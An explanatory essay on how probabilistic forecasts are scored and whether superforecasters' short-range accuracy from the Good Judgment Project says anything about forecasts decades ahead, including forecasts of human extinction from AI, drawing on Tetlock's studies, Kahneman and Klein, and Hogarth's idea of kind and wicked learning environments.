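# Long-range forecasting with little feedback, and whether superforecasters' skill extends to distant AI outcomes

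## How forecasts are scored and who superforecasters are

Long-range forecasting means assigning probabilities to events ten or more years ahead. Governments need it to plan pensions and power stations, and research funders need it when they support work that will take decades to produce results. Psychologists have found that some people are much better than others at forecasting events a few months ahead, and call the best of them superforecasters. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about outcomes much further ahead, including the effects of artificial intelligence (AI).

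A superforecaster might have been accurate about the next year's elections for several years running, with a record anyone can check. If she then gives a probability that AI will have caused human extinction by 2100, readers have to decide whether her record on elections makes that number more credible than a stranger's guess.

Her two forecasts have different horizons, the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome is known. The horizon is about a year for an election and 74 years for a forecast made in 2026 about 2100. The election question will also resolve soon, meaning that criteria fixed in advance will settle the outcome so the forecast can be scored. Many old long-range forecasts could never resolve. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.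 The prediction didn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Elections also have a base rate, the frequency of a given kind of event in a comparable set of cases. She can count how often governing parties have lost, but she has no past cases of human extinction through AI to count.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The commonest in forecasting tournaments is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then, for one question,

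Brier score = (p − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.25.

The main alternative is the log score:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, her Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and her log score is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If it does not happen, her Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. She gave only 10% to what did happen, so her log score is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The log score penalizes extreme errors much more heavily. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, not much more than the 0.81 for a wrong 90%, but her log score is infinite, and her average log score stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward.

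Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 70% but announces 90% to look decisive, she expects a score of 0.25, worse than the 0.21 she would expect from announcing 70%. A rule that scored forecasts by the plain distance between p and the outcome would reward exaggeration, because a forecaster who believed 70% would get her best expected score by announcing 100%.

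The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, although the second person thought the event ten times less likely. Their log scores differ much more, at 4.61 and 6.91. If the event does not happen, both score close to zero under either rule, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell whose probability was closer to the truth.

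Many papers use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer ("it happens" and "it does not") and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) scores a 90% forecast at 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Halving such scores makes them comparable with those on the 0-to-1 scale.

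### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes two abilities. The first is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them occur. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting political experts' predictions in the 1980s, gives an example of bad calibration in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*: when his experts were 85% confident, the event happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

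Discrimination, which many papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose two people forecast whether each of 100 national leaders will lose office within the year, and 20 of the leaders will.

- The first knows the base rate and answers 20% every time. Her calibration is perfect, since exactly 20% of her "20%" events occur, but she has told nobody which leaders are in trouble. Her Brier score is 0.16.
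- The second picks out 20 leaders and gives each an 80% chance of falling, and 16 of them fall. He gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 4 of them fall. His calibration is perfect too, and his Brier score is 0.07.

The difference between 0.16 and 0.07 comes entirely from discrimination. A standard identity states that the Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Here b is 0.2, so the last term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first forecaster has zero calibration error and zero discrimination, so her score equals that term.

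A low Brier score therefore need not mean much by itself. If events of some kind happen 1% of the time, anyone who forecasts 1% for all of them will score about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no insight. Muehlhauser makes the same complaint about calibration, since a person can look impressive by giving 50% to each toss of a fair coin. A score is informative when compared with the scores of other people who answered the same questions, or with the score of a simple rule such as always forecasting the base rate.

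### The Good Judgment Project

Most of what we know about superforecasters comes from one such comparison. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a four-year forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that an earlier National Academy of Sciences report on intelligence analysis had urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Five university teams competed to produce the best probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

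The Project recruited its volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers. Those who answered enough questions received $150 whether they were right or wrong, so the incentive to be accurate came from the leader boards. The Project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes on probability, so that it could measure the effect of each arrangement.

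The questions were specific, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay somewhere between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

And the questions were short. Most of the Project's forecasts, as Muehlhauser points out, had horizons of one to six months. In the first two years a question stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418 days. A forecast made in 2026 about the year 2100 has a horizon some 265 times as long as that average. (Later tests compare the Project's accuracy at different horizons, but all of them within this short range.)

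At the end of the first year, the Project named its top 60 forecasters (2% of the total) superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12. It repeated the selection each year. Some people in any large contest will score well by luck, so the second year tested whether the first year's ranking reflected skill. If luck had put these 60 at the top, their scores on new questions should have fallen back towards the average.

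Luck affects the score on any single question. In September 2011 the Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of December. Its best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 0.72 on this question (halved), worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Only averaging over many questions can separate judgement from such accidents, which is why *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others.

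The superforecasters' performance did not decline on the second year's questions. The table shows that year's average Brier scores, divided by two, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in Year 2 | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
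| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week of a question than untrained individuals were in the last week, when much more information was available. They were better than trained members of ordinary teams at both calibration and discrimination, and Mellers and colleagues attributed much of their accuracy to discrimination. The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters were highly accurate for two years in a row, although others had expected their accuracy to regress towards the mean.

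The superforecasters as a group can hold their average accuracy while some members slip below a cutoff as strict as the top 2%. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's book about the Project, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% of the superforecasters would have kept their places. So the skill was real, though a fair number of them probably owed their first selection partly to luck.

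It is harder to say how much of the second-year lead came from the people themselves rather than their circumstances. As soon as the Project picked them, it gave them able teammates and a flattering title. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and frequent updating improves a score that is averaged over days. Updating cannot explain all of the lead, because it was already large in the first week. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, leave open how the same people would have done without the label, and propose experiments to find out.

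The best-known figures from the tournament are for the Project's combined forecasts, not for superforecasters alone. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Project's best statistical combination of its forecasts outperformed the other university teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%. Part of that advantage came from the algorithm, which pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The figures for superforecasters themselves, which Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock's book, are smaller. Teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, by 15% to 30%. Those markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. "Beat by 20%" here seems to mean a Brier score 20% lower.

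Brand (2015), in *Superforecasting*, a summary of a lecture by Tetlock, reports the widely repeated claim that the amateurs did 30% better than professional intelligence officers with access to classified information. Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the existing studies in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They found strong evidence that superforecasters outperform the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little robust evidence that they outperform experts, and concluded that nobody has demonstrated that they outperform intelligence analysts.

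### Superforecasters, domain experts and futurists

A superforecaster is a person selected for top accuracy in a scored forecasting tournament, originally this one, and may know little about a subject before a question about it appears. A domain expert, such as a virologist or a machine-learning researcher, is chosen for professional knowledge of the subject and may never have had a forecast scored. Tetlock's early study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 domain experts.

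Futurists publish predictions about technology and society decades ahead, usually without probabilities. They don't need a credential or a test of accuracy, and mainly need readers. The lack of probabilities makes it harder to learn from old predictions. If half of a futurist's predictions came true, the futurist was well calibrated if they had been 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they had been 90% sure. Muehlhauser found that past long-range forecasts seldom indicate how confident the forecaster was.

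One person can belong to two or all three of these categories, but only the title of superforecaster is itself evidence of accuracy. That evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. It is unclear how far it supports the probabilities superforecasters give for events decades away, especially for what AI will do, where almost no outcomes are known yet.

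## Why forecasting skill needs feedback

Forecasters can learn from feedback and change their methods when events surprise them, and others can use it to judge which forecasters to trust. The Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within months, so volunteers found out where they had gone wrong while they still remembered their reasoning, and the organisers could identify the best 2% and test them again a year later.

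A question can help forecasters improve without showing others how accurate they are, or the reverse. A nurse in a neonatal ward soon learns whether a baby she worried about had an infection, so she gets better with practice, but nobody can compare her with other nurses unless someone records her guesses. By contrast, in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, whose results appear in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, could not finish scoring the answers until 2022. The scores could then show readers who had been accurate, but they came too late to help the forecasters improve.

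People can also receive timely feedback and learn nothing from it. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes an example from Daniel Kahneman's youth. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure afterward that he understood each new candidate.

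### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement. His co-author, the psychologist Gary Klein, studied experienced professionals such as firefighters and admired what they could do. They expected to disagree about when an expert's intuition deserves trust, but they settled on the same two conditions:

- The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
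- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

An experienced fire commander usually has both valid cues and practice with them. A building that is about to collapse tends to give early signs, and a commander who has attended many fires has seen which signs mattered. The same commander may be unable to predict the collapse of a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Valid cues may well exist there too, but he has had no practice with them. Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. Poker has valid cues, since a skilled player wins more over many hands even though she can lose any one of them.

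Kahneman and Klein drew on *Competence in experts* (1992), a review in which James Shanteau tried to explain why some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor. He argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. The table gives his lists of professions, as Kahneman and Klein report them.

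| What Shanteau found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
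| Expertise in some tasks and not in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Intelligence analysts are on the list of poor performers, yet superforecasters did well on the kind of question that analysts face. So international politics must contain some usable cues, at least for forecasts a few months ahead. It is plausible that analysts lacked scores more than cues. The tournament gave its volunteers clear criteria and a running score, which analysts had rarely had.

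The last row of the table matters most for long-range forecasting. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks such professionals gain confidence from the plentiful feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They then feel confident even in tasks where they haven't developed the skill to justify it.

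### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Hogarth warns that people in wicked environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. His favourite example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms were obvious. The physician felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right because his hands spread the disease from one patient to the next.

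*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which she applies what she learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only through random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. More data can correct for random noise but may not correct a systematic mismatch. One example in the paper is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so she cannot learn whether the test works, even over a long career.

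Predicting beyond the range of past data is one of the mismatches on their list. A superforecaster does this when she applies what she learned from questions about elections and border clashes, which closed within about a year, to AI in 2060 or 2100. Change over time does not by itself make an environment wicked, as long as people can infer the pattern of change from what they have already seen. Anyone who has lived through a few years can forecast the seasons, for example. Whether people can infer the pattern for AI depends on whether its past rate of progress is a good guide to its future rate, and on whether its effects on society follow from that progress in some regular way.

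Three forecasters show how the conditions come apart.

A weather forecaster has both valid cues and good feedback. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, a meteorologist who understands how weather systems develop and finds out the next day whether she was right. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found them highly accurate, with much larger differences between tasks than between forecasters. But forecasters do worse on hail, which is far from routine.

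A stock picker has excellent feedback, because prices change all day and nobody disputes them, but she lacks valid cues. If public information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Her feedback may even mislead her. If 1,024 stock pickers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, we should expect one to beat it ten years running by luck, and she will find it hard not to believe in her own skill.

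Someone who makes a forecast in 2026 about AI in 2060 will wait 34 years to find out whether she was right, so her career has room for one round of practice at most. She may have valid cues, such as the growth of computing power or the speed at which earlier technologies spread. But nobody has watched a comparable case from beginning to end, so nobody has learned which of these cues matter and how much. Forecasting next year's AI systems can show her whether she underestimates or overestimates the pace of progress, but not how a given amount of progress will change the world decades later.

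Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasts of political events are made, to a good approximation, with no valid cues at all. They illustrate this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their evidence is Tetlock's early study, in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. That result doesn't show that valid cues are absent, because both groups could have had some skill. Tetlock and colleagues also say that the study presented no data bearing directly on forecasts more than three to five years ahead. We therefore don't know how many valid cues there are to the distant future, partly because so few long-range forecasts have come due.

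The argument so far concerns intuition, whereas superforecasters reason deliberately. They look up base rates, break questions into parts and do calculations. Deliberate reasoning can work where nobody has had practice. An engineer can design a bridge of a new shape, for example, because she relies on physics that other people have tested many times. But Hogarth points out that deliberate reasoning fails when people don't know the correct rule for a task or misapply it. A forecaster who compares advanced AI with electricity will get a different answer from one who compares it with nuclear weapons or with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Each may apply her comparison correctly, but no outcome has yet shown which comparison to use.

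### What outcomes tell everyone else

When skill has visible results, colleagues can often identify it without formal scores. Firefighters, for example, say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. For distant AI outcomes, colleagues can judge only the forecaster's reasoning. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against treating a type of reasoning as the standard of expertise. An astrologer's reasoning can also be intricate and consistent. We therefore need outcomes to judge skill, but when the events being forecast are rare, most outcomes provide little evidence of it.

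Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%. (These were the median answers of superforecasters and AI experts on human extinction from AI by 2100, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.) The two disagree by a factor of eight. To see how far an outcome favours one of them, divide the probability that she gave to it by the probability that the other gave to it. This number is the likelihood ratio. If the event does not happen, the ratio is

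(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

in favour of the lower forecast. A reader who thought the two forecasters equally credible beforehand should now put the odds at 1.03 to 1, which is hardly a change.

If the two forecasters gave the same pair of probabilities on n independent questions, and none of the events happened, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 1.027ⁿ (keeping one more decimal place). Reaching 10 to 1 would require n to be at least ln 10 / ln 1.027 ≈ 86.4, so it would take 87 questions.

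A single occurrence has a much larger effect. It gives a ratio of 0.03 / 0.0038, or about 8 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast, and cancelling that would take 78 further non-events.

| What happens on independent questions of this kind | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 question, no event | 1.03 to 1 for the 0.38% forecaster |
| 10 questions, no events | 1.3 to 1 for the 0.38% forecaster |
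| 87 questions, no events | 10 to 1 for the 0.38% forecaster |
| 173 questions, no events | 100 to 1 for the 0.38% forecaster |
| 1 question, and the event happens | 8 to 1 for the 3% forecaster |
| 88 questions, one event | 1.3 to 1 for the 0.38% forecaster |

Even 87 questions might not be enough to show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the right probability. If 3% were right for every question, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the events would happen. If 0.38% were right, there would be a 28% chance that at least one would.

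Ordinary tournament questions are far more informative. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%, a single non-event favors the first by a ratio of 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, and five such non-events in a row favor the first by about 16 to 1. The Good Judgment Project preferred questions of this kind, which helps explain how it could rank its volunteers after one year.

The 87 questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI catastrophe are not. In a list of 87 disasters that AI might cause by 2100, nearly all would require AI systems far more capable than today's, and most would require that people fail to control those systems. If one of these conditions is never met, dozens of questions will resolve "no" for the same reason. If all 87 outcomes always agreed, the list would provide only as much evidence as one question, or 1.03 to 1. If the list fell into ten independent groups,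 with the outcomes in each group always agreeing, it would provide as much evidence as ten questions, or 1.3 to 1. Likewise, several disasters with a common cause would count for less than the same number of unrelated ones.

Evidence also accumulates slowly. If both forecasters spread their risk evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100, ten years without extinction would favor the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.004. Extinction would provide the 8-to-1 evidence, but nobody would be left to use it. To get feedback sooner, some researchers score forecasters on near-term indicators or use reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers.

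### History runs only once

A weather forecaster can check her 30% forecasts against hundreds of days on which she made them, but an estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962 can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one historian believes that the Cuban missile crisis made that chance 30%, while another believes it was almost zero, and they agree about every other year. The absence of nuclear war in 1962 favours the second historian by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. Later events can't add to this evidence, because both historians have the same expectations for every later year.

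The same holds for less dramatic figures. If one person thinks a certain year carried a 5% risk of some catastrophe and another thinks it carried almost none, a quiet year favors the second view by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1. We can never learn from the outcome which of them was right about that year. Evidence builds up only if they make the same claim about many years. A constant 5% risk would leave a 60% chance of ten quiet years and a 10% chance of 45, so 45 quiet years would favor the person who saw almost no risk by 10 to 1. But few people who worry about nuclear war or AI think the risk is constant. They expect it to change with the weapons, the leaders and the technology, and after each change the count of quiet years has to start again.

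Tetlock and colleagues treat history as a process that could have produced a range of outcomes, of which we see one, so they also scored some of their forecasts against events that did not happen. Specialists' advantage over generalists grew when the researchers counted Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they counted a nuclear war as having happened. Judgments about who forecast well can therefore depend on how close the world came to events it avoided, which historians have to debate without any outcome to settle the question.

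### Calibration learned on other questions

Defenders of long-range forecasting have a good reply, which is that a forecaster can find out whether she is overconfident without waiting until 2100. She can practise on hundreds of questions that resolve this year, learn how often her "90%" events happen, and bring better habits to the distant question. Klein's research gives this some support. He found that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know the limits of their competence. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, often refuse to give judgements outside their field.

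Some of what practice teaches does carry over to any horizon. If a forecaster believes that the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that the years are independent, her probability of at least one war in a century should be

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%

Tetlock and colleagues describe two common mistakes people make when they convert a 1% yearly risk of war into a risk over a century. Some add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. A teacher can correct either mistake immediately, without waiting to see whether a war occurs, and the correction will improve long-range forecasts that depend on accumulating risk.

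Practice on other questions teaches a forecaster how to combine yearly risks, but not whether 1% is the right yearly risk for nuclear war, much less what the risk is from a technology that does not exist yet. She also has no base rate for extinction through AI. General humility does not help much either, because it doesn't show which way to adjust an estimate. Someone at 0.38% could move up, reasoning that she might be missing something, while someone at 3% could move down, reasoning that frightening stories are usually wrong.

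Because the Good Judgment Project preferred questions in the middle range of probability, its results also provide little evidence on whether superforecasters can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. Short-range questions could test this. A forecaster might give 0.38% to each of 500 independent short-range questions. If that figure is right, about two of the events should happen, and if the right figure is 3%, about 15 should. Such questions are easy to write (whether a named head of government will die in office this month, for example) and would resolve quickly.

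Success on one set of forecasting questions may not carry over to another. Someone could be perfectly calibrated on a thousand questions about elections, prices and deaths in office, but wrong by a factor of ten on every question about AI in 2100. Their record would look flawless until the end of the century because none of those errors could be scored before then.

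## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

Forecasts with horizons of a month, a year, five years and 25 years have already come due. If accuracy declines at a steady rate as the horizon grows, researchers could measure the decline across those horizons and extrapolate it to the end of the century.

### What an accuracy curve measures

The shape of such a curve depends on the questions as well as the forecasters. Questions about whether the Sun will still exist would produce a flat curve close to perfect accuracy, because an astronomer can be almost certain of the answer both for next week and for ten years from now. Coin tosses would also produce a flat curve, but at the level of chance, because nobody can predict a toss at any horizon. With a mixture of questions, the slope depends partly on which ones the organisers happened to pick.

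Many tournament questions also get easier with time, because they ask whether something will happen by a fixed date. Suppose an earthquake of a certain size has a 5% chance of striking a region in any month, whatever happened in earlier months, and a question asks whether one will strike within a year. A forecaster who knows that rate and nothing else starts at

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

After each month without an earthquake, she lowers her probability because fewer months remain. If an earthquake strikes, she raises it to 100%. The table shows the Brier score she should expect at each stage, averaged over the cases where the earthquake has already struck (when her error is zero) and the cases where it has not.

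| Months left | Her forecast if none has struck | Chance that none has struck | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 100% | 0.248 |
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 0.143 |
| 3 | 14% | 63% | 0.077 |
| 1 | 5% | 57% | 0.027 |

Her error falls by a factor of nine, although she is no better at foreseeing earthquakes in the last month than in the first. If each question covered a single month instead, she would give 5% to next month and 5% to the same month next year, and expect a score of 0.0475 on both. The same knowledge can therefore produce a steep or a flat curve, depending on the kind of question.

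A longer deadline also changes the base rate. More countries change their borders in 25 years than in five. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate, b, gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), which rises as b climbs from near zero towards one half. So on questions about uncommon events, we should expect Brier scores to get worse as the deadline moves out, even if forecasters lose no skill. We therefore need to compare forecasters with a simple rule at each horizon.

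### One to five years: Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's early study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, asked experts about events from one to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser describes the design in the notes to his article for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Each expert made predictions about four countries, two inside and two outside their field. Most questions offered three possible futures. For example, experts predicted whether a country's growth rate would accelerate, slow down or stay about the same over the next two or five years, and whether the governing party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority after the next election or the next two. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on these three-option questions.

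The study showed that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and that they had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Base rates are much harder to beat than random guesses. People often sum up the results by saying that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues say that the study did not show this.

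By 2005 few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so Tetlock could compare only "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts of mostly three to five. These are the scores from the book, as Muehlhauser reports them. Lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
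| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

A calibration error of 0.023 means the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. Their discrimination score of 0.027 means their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and this fell to about 13% at the longer horizon. Random guessing would have accounted for almost none. Non-experts' forecasts also accounted for about 13% at the longer horizon, and their calibration was slightly better on the long-term questions than on the short-term ones.

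Tetlock's experts predicted poorly even one or two years ahead, and only a little worse at horizons a few years longer. Tetlock has written that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which can make the decline sound steeper than it was. Muehlhauser found the difference smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

In the same passage, which he wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015, Tetlock says there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Hardly anyone had scored such ten-year forecasts by then, which mostly explains the lack of evidence.

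### Up to a year: the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project plotted superforecasters' accuracy against horizon in an unpublished report to IARPA, and Muehlhauser obtained permission to reproduce the chart. The chart covers the second to fourth years of the tournament and measures discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, with a tie counting as half. A forecaster who cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

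About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5 for accuracy and superforecasters scored substantially above that. Superforecasters were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups scored close to 1.

The ordinary forecasters could have improved without any foresight. If the earthquake forecaster answered the same question about hundreds of regions with the same risk, she would give all of them 46% with a year left, so her AUC would be 0.5. It would rise to 0.79 with six months left and 0.97 with one month left, because by then most of the earthquakes that will count would already have happened.

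The superforecasters' lead at 375 days, by contrast, is good evidence of skill about a year ahead, at least on the kinds of questions the Project asked. Few if any of the events could have already happened when they made those forecasts, so they must have known something about which ones were more likely.

I would put little weight on extrapolating the flat stretch between 375 and 125 days to much longer horizons. Muehlhauser says that we can't know how quickly superforecasters' accuracy would decline at such horizons, but that an extrapolation is at least compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly".

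The average question in the first two years stayed open for only 102 days, so the 375-day point must leave out many of the questions behind the 125-day point. It may have been easier to tell which events would happen in the long-running questions. A horizon of 375 days is also only about a tenth of the shortest one that counts as long-range.

Public forecasting platforms have collected questions with longer deadlines, but the ones that resolve early are biased toward "yes". A question about whether something will happen by 2050 can resolve "yes" in any year, but it can't resolve "no" until 2050. Suppose that in 2020 a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 40% to each of 100 such events. If the risk is constant, about ten will have happened by 2026. Anyone who scores her resolved questions then will find that every 40% forecast came true, and will wrongly conclude that she was far too cautious.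 Analysts can avoid this by scoring only questions whose original deadline has passed, but then they lose most of the long ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, recommends using such records to learn about common mistakes, and does not try to supply a correction that readers could apply to long-term forecasts.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

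The best evidence on longer horizons comes from the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 as a side project of *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock and colleagues explain that they asked these questions only sporadically because few people expected to find any skill so far ahead.

Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most were countries, such as Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or states would redraw a border by force or negotiation. Four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. In 1997, people could claim expertise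 only if they had written about the subject.

The researchers avoided questions that were impossible to forecast, such as who would be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would become a nuclear power. They chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

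The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows the score from assigning every case the observed frequency for that horizon as its probability. No forecaster could have known those frequencies in advance, so this rule is harder to beat than it looks.

| Subject | Horizon | How often it happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 2% | .02 | .03 | .02 |
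| Proliferation | 10 years | 10% | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 12% | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | .17 | .15 | .15 |

At 25 years, proliferation experts had half the error of the base-rate rule. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they did not get this result by predicting proliferation for every country.

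Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. At 25 years, experts gave an average of 37% to the borders that changed and 14% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 41% and 14%. Both groups beat the base rate, but only by .15 to .17. Their lead nearly disappears under the log score, where both groups scored 0.51 and giving every border the eventual base rate would have scored about 0.53.

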